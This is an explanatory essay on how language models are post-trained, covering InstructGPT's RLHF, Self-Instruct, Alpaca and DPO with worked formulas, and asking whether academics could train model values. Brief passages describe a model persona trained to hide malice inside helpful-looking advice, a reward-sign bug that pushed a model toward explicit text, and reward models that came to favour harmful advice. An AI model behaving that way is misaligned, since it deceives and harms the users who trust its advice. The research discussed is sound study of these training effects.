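# Open post-training recipes as evidence that academics can develop alignment training methods

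## How a language model becomes an assistant, and the claim under examination

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, neural networks that take text and compute the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers make them in two phases. They first train a network on trillions of words of web pages, books and code until it predicts well what comes next. The result is called a base model. The second phase, post-training, gives the model skills and the behaviour its developers want. Much of the practical work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, happens during post-training.

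This division of labour is fairly recent. Researchers used to train a separate system for each language task on examples that people had labelled. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the change to a single general model that developers then adapt. The leading companies keep most details of this adaptation private, but researchers at universities and nonprofit institutes have published training methods and, in some cases, whole recipes, meaning all the data, training stages, settings and tests needed to repeat a run. Given that record, could the same kinds of researchers also develop ways to train a model's values and character, which is a harder task?

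### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues whatever text it is given, including a question. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) illustrated this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave the name George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made from the same base model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

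A base model can do even worse with instructions. If a user asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well reply with more requests of the same sort, Fortune (2022) reported. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives similar examples. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, the model wrote three more story assignments in French. When asked about the purpose of a list in some computer code, it wrote four multiple-choice options but no answer.

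These continuations are reasonable, since exam papers and pages of writing prompts look like that. GPT-3 also had the knowledge to answer the code question, which it did about half the time. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, attributed the problem to the training goal, telling Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from doing what the user wants. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) accordingly presents post-training as a way to "unlock" abilities that the base model already has. Post-training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the first phase, which was too little to teach the model much that was new.

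### The three stages of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues used a three-stage recipe to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and for a few years that recipe was the standard way to make an assistant. Each stage has its own data.

Supervised fine-tuning came first. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts that came from OpenAI's customers and from the contractors themselves. The researchers then continued to train GPT-3 much as before, but on roughly 13,000 of these prompts, each followed by the kind of answer they wanted, so that the model learned to imitate those answers.

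Imitation requires someone to write the ideal answer every time. It is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, or to state a rule for what makes it good, and the second stage exploits this. Contractors looked at between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse member. From the rankings, on about 33,000 prompts, the researchers fitted a reward model: a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. For each pair, training reduces this quantity, the loss:

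−log σ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a labeller will prefer one answer to the other. When the scores are equal, that probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by two points, the loss rises to 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones. The definition of a good answer comes entirely from the labels, since the formula contains none.

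In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises on about 31,000 customer prompts with no human answers attached. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the network so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the score minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β · log( P_new(y | x) / P_start(y | x) )

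Here y is the answer, P_new is its probability under the model being trained, and P_start is its probability under the model from the first stage. If the new model is a hundred times as likely as the old one to give some answer, that answer loses 4.6 × β points. Averaged over answers, the penalty measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less freely it can change to raise its score.

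The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and hard enough optimisation finds text that scores well but reads as nonsense. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, prints samples from a model rewarded for positive sentiment without the penalty, including phrases like "Love this ride instantly tightly".

The last two stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They worked well by Ouyang and colleagues' standard, which was the preferences of human labellers. The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The model got worse at some standard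 language tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the third stage.

Recipes have since grown longer, and people write less of the data. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes 2026 recipes in which developers train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares answers in a person's place. *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on the subject estimates that a human comparison costs one to ten dollars or more and a model's costs under a cent, though such judges tend to favour their own writing. A constitution is a written statement of the values or traits a model should have, which developers use to generate or grade training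 data. In Anthropic's version, people write the principles once and need not label each response, according to *Training Pipeline*, a page of Calvin University course notes.

### Method and target

A training method is the procedure that changes a model, while a training target is the behaviour that the data, judges or rewards favour. The three stages of InstructGPT are a method, and they would work equally well with other people's rankings.

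OpenAI trained InstructGPT to match the preferences of its contractors, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say this is not alignment with "human values" in a broader sense. They also put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training data, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when grading the finished models. As a result, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when a prompt called for toxic text.

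The same training method can produce a kind assistant or a malicious one. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three openly downloadable models eleven personas. For each persona, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, had a teacher model answer prompts in that character, and trained the original model to prefer those answers to its own. One constitution describes a gentle assistant that loves all living beings, and another describes a saboteur that hides malice inside advice that looks helpful. The algorithm and settings are the same for both, but the constitution and the data generated from it differ.

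OpenAI had discovered the same thing by accident. During the work behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while being trained towards the kind of text labellers had rated lowest. OpenAI had instructed labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep during the run, so they noticed the problem only after it had finished.

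A controlled comparison in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) is consistent with this. Reward models trained on 1,000 pairs of answers that favoured harmful medical or financial advice came to prefer harmful answers to general questions as well. Control models trained the same way on 1,000 medical pairs, in which both answers were sound and the politer one counted as better, showed no such shift.

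That experiment also shows that the distinction has limits. The researchers trained ordinary language models on the same 1,000 pairs, using two different training objectives, and none preferred harm nearly as strongly as the reward models did. The effect of the data therefore depended on the training method. A method that reliably instils politeness might instil something else poorly, and the only way to find out is to test it.

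### The argument and its premises

From the published record one can build an argument with three premises:

1. Academics originated training methods that work and that others took up.
2. That success was their own to a meaningful degree, and the conditions that made it possible still hold.
3. Skill at training general helpfulness carries over to training values and character.

If all three premises are true, it is reasonable to conclude that academics could develop methods for specifying the values of AI models. This conclusion is only about ability, and does not imply that academics will do this, that companies would adopt the results, or that academics should choose the values. Because the argument infers from past success to a different task, the premises can support the conclusion strongly or weakly but cannot prove it.

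The claim depends largely on who counts as an academic. In the narrow sense, academics are researchers at universities. The wide sense also includes nonprofit institutes, most obviously Ai2, that publish their training data, code and recipes as well as their finished models. The programmer Simon Willison singles out Ai2's Olmo models because, unlike most downloadable models, they come with the full training data, the training process and intermediate versions. Trillium Labs, which Lambert now directs, lists itself as a non-profit on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but it would have to publish as openly to count in the wide sense.

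Some papers don't fit neatly under either sense of "academic". *Open Character Training* has four authors, who came from the University of Cambridge, the research programme MATS, Ai2 and Anthropic. The choice of sense still matters, because an institute with its own engineers and computing clusters can attempt things that a doctoral student cannot. Evidence from Ai2 might support the claim for institutes but do little to support it for university departments.

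The first premise rests on a handful of cases. In Self-Instruct, a language model generates its own instruction data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are complete open recipes from Ai2. The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), for training in which a program checks the answer, comes from Tülu 3. A paper can name a method it did not invent, so each case requires checking what was new and who used it afterwards.

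The second premise looks less secure, since the standard recipe came from OpenAI. Tülu 3 also relied on industry more directly. According to Lambert, its roughly one million supervised fine-tuning examples were mostly synthetic and came from a mix of leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama 3.1. Whether this makes the achievement borrowed depends on what the academics are credited with. A new loss function is still their contribution if it is tested on a company's model, but a dataset made up largely of another model's answers is less clearly theirs.

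Post-training has also become a larger part of the work. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one such unit is a quadrillion operations per second, kept up for a day), compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3 itself. When the share was that small, outsiders with access to a base model could hope to keep up in post-training. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November, Lambert (2026) warned that complete post-training at the frontier is fast becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes. Lambert cited estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026. Lambert thinks money and commitment could solve the problem. As the head of a nonprofit lab, Lambert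 has an interest in that message, but the estimates are SemiAnalysis's.

Researchers can invent an algorithm on a small model without access to frontier-scale runs. The second premise depends on whether methods from small models still work on large ones, and whether academics can afford to find out.

The argument depends most on the third premise, and the distinction between method and target gives reasons both to accept and to doubt it. Maiya and colleagues used existing tools, including DPO, to build a procedure that can make a model loving, sarcastic or malicious, so the procedure is plainly not limited to helpfulness. But training for values includes work that researchers can skip when training for helpfulness, where a program can check a sum and a contractor can judge which of two soup recipes is more useful. To train for honesty or compassion, researchers must first write down what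 that value requires, then find out whether the model acts on it in situations the training never covered or only talks as if it does.

Experience with general assistants may help little with either job. Three kinds of evidence bear on this: what the open recipes aimed at and why, how well *Open Character Training* worked, and whether values that researchers train into a model generalise and survive further training. In late 2025, Maiya and colleagues still called character training "effectively unstudied in the academic literature". That may mean academics can't do this work, or only that hardly any of them had tried.

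## Self-Instruct: generating instruction data with a model

OpenAI kept the instructions and answers used to train InstructGPT private. The public collections available to other researchers relied heavily on standard academic exercises, such as labelling the sentiment of a sentence. Writing better instructions and answers is slow because people have to think of new tasks and know enough to solve them.

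In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write most of the instructions and responses in their training data. They used the base GPT-3 model, then fine-tuned it on its own output. The team came from the University of Washington, three other universities and Ai2.

### The loop, followed with one task

The researchers and their labmates first wrote a pool of 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. One is a question about which exercises reduce belly fat, and another is a request for an email turning down a job offer.

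To get new instructions, a program draws eight existing ones from the pool, usually six written by people and two that the model produced in earlier rounds. It lists them as numbered tasks under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". GPT-3 tends to respond to a request with more requests, which is useful here because its continuation supplies the new instructions.

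Suppose the model continues with this invented task: "Tell whether the following message to a landlord is a complaint or a request."

The program then prompts the model to label the task as classification or not. A classification task has a small, fixed set of possible answers. The prompt includes 31 seed instructions with their correct labels. The landlord task should be labeled as classification.

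The model writes examples differently depending on whether the task is classification. For other tasks, it writes an input first and then the output. In classification tasks, this order produced examples that favored one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification, so the model writes a label first and then an input to fit it. For example, it writes "Complaint" and then a message ("The heating has been off since Monday and nobody has called back"), then "Request" and another message ("Could someone look at the kitchen tap?").

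Filtering comes next. A new instruction enters the pool only if its similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. The measure is ROUGE-L, which for two texts of m and n words is commonly computed as

2L / (m + n)

where L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The landlord instruction has 14 words. If the pool already held the same sentence with "teacher" in place of "landlord", L would be 13 and the score 26/28, or 0.93, so the program would throw the new one out. Against "Write a polite reply to a complaint from a tenant", L is 4 and the score is 8/24, or 0.33, so it would stay. Other rules drop instructions that mention images or graphs, instructions of odd length, outputs that merely repeat the input, and examples that give one input two different outputs.

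An instruction that is kept can serve as one of the two model-written examples in a later prompt. Wang and colleagues repeated this process and ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, which they used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3. For example, training on the landlord instruction and the message about the heating makes the model more likely to continue with "Complaint". Generating the data cost about $600 in OpenAI fees, and the fine-tuning cost $338.

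### How well it worked

The generated data contained many errors. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. Only 54% of the examples were valid in every part. Training on the data still worked, perhaps because even wrong answers usually had the right format.

The main test used *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), a benchmark of 1,616 language tasks with expert-written instructions. Wang and colleagues took 119 tasks from it, with 100 items each, and scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 by their ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers.

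| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 data, an existing public set | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on its own Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT (first version) | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on the benchmark's own training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 trained on both those tasks and Self-Instruct data | 51.6 |

The gain of 33 points is large, but GPT-3 started so low partly because it tended to write irrelevant, repetitive text and run on too long. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to give an answer and then stop. Wang and colleagues compared against the version of InstructGPT that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. So Self-Instruct came impressively close to matching the first stage of OpenAI's recipe with almost no human labelling, but it didn't match the whole recipe.

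For a test closer to ordinary use, the team wrote 252 new instructions about things like email, social media and programming. Two of the researchers rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them. If answers with minor flaws are counted as acceptable, the self-trained GPT-3's share of acceptable answers was 5 percentage points lower than that of the same version of InstructGPT.

Adding more data of the same kind helped little after 16,000 instructions, when the ratings almost levelled off. Improving the answers helped more. The team had a later InstructGPT model rewrite all the outputs, and training GPT-3 on those improved the result by 10%. Other researchers soon adopted this method, which is distillation from a stronger model.

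### Alpaca

Three months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) did this at Stanford in *Alpaca*. They kept the 175 seed tasks but used text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's later InstructGPT models, to write both the new tasks and the answers. They also simplified the loop. According to the project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the model wrote twenty instructions at a time, with one example for each, and they stopped treating classification tasks separately. Generating the 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters, took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

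The five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

The Alpaca team acknowledged that the model often made things up (it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma) and could produce toxic text and stereotypes. The team had not designed adequate safety measures, and later took down the public demo because of hosting costs and weak content filters. Alpaca was for academic research only, since Meta's licence ruled out commercial use and OpenAI's terms forbade using its model's output to build competitors.

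The price matters most for the claim about academics, because a university group could now run a complete fine-tuning experiment for under $600 and publish everything needed to repeat it. That figure excludes what Meta spent on LLaMA and what OpenAI spent on the teacher model.

### The imitation objection

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 paper by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley, tested whether models like Alpaca were as good as their teacher or only sounded like it. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's output, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the data was broad: conversations that users had posted online, answers from a public comparison of ChatGPT with people, and exchanges with chatbots on Discord.

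Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of knowledge, coding and factual recall, the broad imitators did no better than their base models, and adding more data didn't help. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, LLaMA 7B scored 17 before broad imitation and 10 after it, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

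Style was much easier to imitate. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens of imitation data. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained a reinforcement learning algorithm with the same opening, list and summary as ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong.

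Like OpenAI, Gudibande and colleagues think fine-tuning mainly draws out knowledge already in the base model. If a student model lacks a fact, training it on a teacher model's confident statement of that fact may just teach it to guess confidently.

This seriously weakens Alpaca's 90 to 89 result, which came from a blind preference test of the kind that misled the crowd workers. It weakens the original Self-Instruct result less, because GPT-3 was both teacher and student, so the student was not imitating a model with more knowledge. Self-Instruct also claimed only that GPT-3 followed instructions better after the training.

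The same experiments also showed that imitation could transfer narrow skills. With 6,000 examples aimed at Natural Questions, LLaMA 7B's score rose from 17 to 22 and LLaMA 13B's from 20 to 27. The imitators also became less toxic as they picked up ChatGPT's way of declining requests. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's persona. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to train character cheaply, although declining requests the way ChatGPT does is far from having good values in general.

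### What later synthetic data achieved

Gudibande and colleagues thought either far more imitation data of better quality or better base models could close the gap in knowledge and skill, and later researchers used both.

The clearest case is *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration led largely from universities, with some companies involved. The team collected questions in mathematics, code and science, had a teacher model write out its reasoning and answer for each, and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results without reinforcement learning. They ran more than 1,000 experiments to design this recipe. Scores on the 2025 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 12.7% with the project's initial 17,000 examples to 25.3% with 114,000, 38.7% with a million, and 53.3% with 1.2 million better-chosen ones. The team held this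 exam back while designing the final recipe, so they did not tune the recipe to it.

A model can't score like that by copying how a solution looks, because the final answer has to be right. Skill does transfer through synthetic data, at least in subjects with checkable answers. The amount of data is very different, though. Lambert puts the Alpaca data at about 10 million tokens and the final OpenThoughts set at about 10 billion, which is more than sixty times the most that Gudibande and colleagues tried. Their title was therefore too pessimistic, though their measurements still stand.

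Some of Guha and colleagues' findings go against the intuitions behind Self-Instruct. They got better results from one or two good sources of questions than from mixing eight or sixteen for variety. None of their methods for removing bad answers helped significantly, which fits with GPT-3 learning from data that was only about half valid. QwQ-32B was the best teacher, even though it scored lower than DeepSeek-R1.

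For broad instructions, which are closer to what Alpaca attempted, the evidence is thinner but supports the same conclusion. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) starts from web documents and has a model imagine who might ask about them and why. LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned on a million instructions generated this way, performed comparably to models that had ten times as much data plus preference training. Noise is also manageable. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) used noisy synthetic examples as a warm-up and saved the better data for a final round of distillation, which worked better than mixing the two.

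Lambert thinks synthetic data has "largely won" for supervised fine-tuning. Ai2 used it heavily in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Lambert considers the common worry that models become narrower and less accurate when trained repeatedly on their own output to be outdated, because developers can mix in human data, use several teachers and filter the results. Self-Instruct trained a model on data it had generated itself, but developers have mostly moved away from this. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) points out that recent reasoning datasets often depend on stronger teachers, answers already known to be correct, or outside checkers.

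### What the seeds and filters favour

Self-Instruct checks whether tasks are new and well formed, but not which values the answers express. Its similarity threshold favors variety, and its other rules catch broken examples. Alpaca's generation prompt (copy on Hugging Face) likewise specifies varied verbs and wording, different types of task, and tasks that a text-only model can complete.

Some seed tasks touch on moral subjects, such as identifying hate speech in a Reddit thread or explaining a stereotype in a sentence, but they involve judging someone else's text and don't cover how the model itself should behave. GPT-3 also generated a task asking whether it is ethical to use a new technology that could harm others. Its answer used self-driving cars as the example and said yes, because they would save more lives than they took. The researcher who checked this example found a fault in the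 input field and marked the answer as acceptable. Many people would reject reasoning that only counts lives, but the researcher was checking only whether the output was a correct and acceptable response to the task.

Instruction data can change the values a model expresses even when nobody intended it to. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama 3 base model on two datasets and asked it about contested topics, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. Stanford's Alpaca data wasn't designed to give a model a view on immigration, but training on it raised the average probability of a supportive answer on that topic by 15 percentage points, while neutral answers barely changed. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, neutral answers rose by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth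 of training. Bhatia and colleagues think this neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. Alpaca's lean may likewise have come from the model that generated its data, or it may have come from the kinds of task in the data. The comparison can't show which.

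## Direct preference optimization: training on comparisons without reinforcement learning

Self-Instruct and Alpaca gave university groups a cheap version of the first stage of OpenAI's recipe. They left out the two later stages, reward modelling and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which are harder to run. In addition to the reward model, PPO needs a critic network to estimate expected reward (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). These networks take a lot of memory, and PPO training is often unstable.

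In May 2023, Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell and three colleagues at Stanford published *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced a way to train on comparisons without reinforcement learning. The method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, with a loss function very similar to the one used to fit a reward model. It needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate text during training. The method follows from a short derivation that uses only logarithms and exponentials.

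### The derivation

The starting point is a theory of how people compare things. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that every option has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one option to the other. For answers A and B to a prompt x,

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [ exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)) ] = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

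where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A 73% of the time. OpenAI's loss for reward models comes from fitting this formula to labellers' choices. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to both scores changes nothing.

The other ingredient is the quantity that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage maximises, the reward minus the drift penalty, averaged over the answers the model writes:

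r(x, y) − β · log( P_new(y | x) / P_start(y | x) )

PPO searches for a good model by trial and error. But the problem also has an exact solution, which researchers had worked out before DPO:

P_best(y | x) = P_start(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best model's probability of giving an answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by a normalising term, Z(x), so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. For example, if the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and one scores a point more, the best model gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 0.5, and more than 99.9% when β is 0.1.

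To see why no other model does better, rewrite the average reward minus the penalty as

β · log Z(x) − β · KL( P_new ‖ P_best )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measured drift earlier and here measures how far the new model is from the best one. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two models are identical. Z(x) doesn't depend on the new model. The expression is therefore largest when P_new equals P_best.

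Nobody can use this solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 answers that are 100 tokens long.

Rafailov and colleagues got past this by turning the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( P_best(y | x) / P_start(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The troublesome term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. That leaves only probabilities that a language model can compute. The last step is to replace P_best with the model in training, and adjust that model until the labellers' actual choices are as likely as possible. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

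−log σ( β · log[ P_new(better | x) / P_start(better | x) ] − β · log[ P_new(worse | x) / P_start(worse | x) ] )

This is the old reward-model loss with β · log(P_new / P_start) in place of the score, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses no generality, because any set of scores can take this form once a suitable constant is added for each prompt, provided the starting model gives every answer a probability above zero.

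### A worked pair, β and the reference model

P_start is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The new model is identical to it when training begins, so both ratios are 1, the margin between the two answers is zero, and the loss is 0.693.

Suppose β = 0.1 and, after some training, the log-probability of the chosen answer is 2 higher than under the reference model, which makes the answer about 7.4 times as likely. The log-probability of the rejected answer is 1 lower, which makes it about 0.37 times as likely. The implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The implied probability that a labeller prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.3), about 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574, about 0.554.

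Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the push is β times a weight, σ(−margin), which shrinks as the model gets the pair right:

| Margin | Implied preference probability | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
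| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore get the strongest correction, and pairs it already ranks correctly by a large margin have almost no further effect. The weight matters a lot. When Rafailov and colleagues left it out and only raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones, the resulting model answered requests for a summary by repeating the word "when".

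β has the same job as in reinforcement learning. With β = 0.5 in place of 0.1, the same changes in log-probability would give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of only 0.201, so the push would fade sooner and the model would move less. The Stanford team used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

The program computes the log-probability of each answer under both models, puts the four numbers into the formula and updates the new model. The paper's appendix gives the loss as a short Python function.

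### The original experiments

The Stanford team tested DPO on three tasks, using openly available models with up to six billion parameters.

The film-review task was artificial, so results could be measured exactly. A GPT-2 model was given the first few words of an IMDb review and asked to continue it in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, and the team used it to label six pairs of continuations for each of 25,000 openings. They compared DPO with PPO and simpler methods over 22 runs, measuring reward and drift every 100 steps. DPO got the highest reward at every level of drift, beating even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward model. Since DPO and PPO optimise the same quantity, the result shows that DPO optimised it better here.

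The experiment on summarizing Reddit posts started from a fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and used human comparisons that OpenAI researchers had collected earlier. GPT-4 judged each summary against one written by a person. With sampling randomness turned off, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. PPO's results got much worse as randomness increased, while DPO's held up better. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

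The team also asked people to compare summaries from the two methods, and people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt specified a concise summary, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt, so the wording of the prompt changed which method won. The team used the concise prompt for its main results because GPT-4's choices were then closer to people's. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

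The dialogue task used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, each ending in two answers and a label for the better one. The team fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred answers and then applied DPO. GPT-4 judged the resulting model's answers to be better overall than the preferred answers in the data. They were about as good as those obtained by generating 128 answers to every question and selecting one with a reward model, which takes far too much computation for normal use.

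This last experiment provides little evidence about PPO, though. The team tried a PPO model that others had released but found no settings at which it beat the plain Pythia model, so they used the 128-answer method as a rough stand-in for PPO. The evidence that DPO matches PPO came mainly from the other two tasks, on models that were small even then.

### From Stanford to Meta

Five months later, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) applied DPO to a larger base model, Mistral 7B, which has seven billion parameters. The researchers worked at Hugging Face, a company, and used no human labels. They first fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. For DPO, they took 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers to each prompt, all rated by GPT-4. They used the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one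 at random from the other three. The runs typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times the size that Meta had trained with a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-4 had rated the training data too, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to favour models distilled from it. Zephyr was also much worse than the leading companies' models at mathematics and coding. Still, their comparison of shorter runs gives good evidence that DPO itself helped:

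| Training given to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then more of it on the top-rated answers | 6.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.00 |

Training the model to imitate the best answers made it slightly worse, but training it to prefer those answers to weaker ones improved it. The model trained with DPO alone failed badly. It never learned the format of a conversation and kept printing the markers that separate speakers.

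A month after Zephyr, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported the first stable use of DPO on a model with 70 billion parameters. The model, Tülu 2, came from Ai2 and the University of Washington and was built on Meta's Llama 2. The team copied Zephyr's data and settings and was surprised that they worked at every model size it tried. Nathan Lambert was an author of both the Zephyr and Tülu 2 papers. The largest run took about seven days on a 512-core cluster of Google's TPU chips, far beyond Alpaca's budget but something a well-funded institute could afford.

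DPO had mixed results in Tülu 2. It raised the largest version's win rate from 86.6% to 95.1% on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. But that version's score on TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, fell from 53.6 to 35.8, and its average over seven tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1. The preference data did little to preserve multilingual question answering, and the 13-billion-parameter version also lost 13.5 points on TydiQA.

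The most important adoption came in 2024, when Meta used DPO to train Llama 3, including the version with 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computing power on large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Six people at Stanford had tested DPO on models of six billion parameters or fewer, and with some changes it worked on one nearly seventy times as large. This directly supports the premise that academics can originate training methods that others adopt, even when they have tested those methods only on small models.

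DPO replaced the reinforcement learning in Meta's recipe, but Meta still trained a reward model on human comparisons. It used that model to choose the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt for supervised fine-tuning.

By 2025 some developers were using DPO to improve reasoning. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its models of that name, most developers of models that reason at length had skipped preference training because researchers mostly thought of it as a way to match human taste. Ai2 used DPO with pairs in which a strong model wrote the chosen answer and a much weaker one wrote the rejected answer. In single runs on a seven-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gave an average score of 71.9. Adding DPO between the two gave 74.1.

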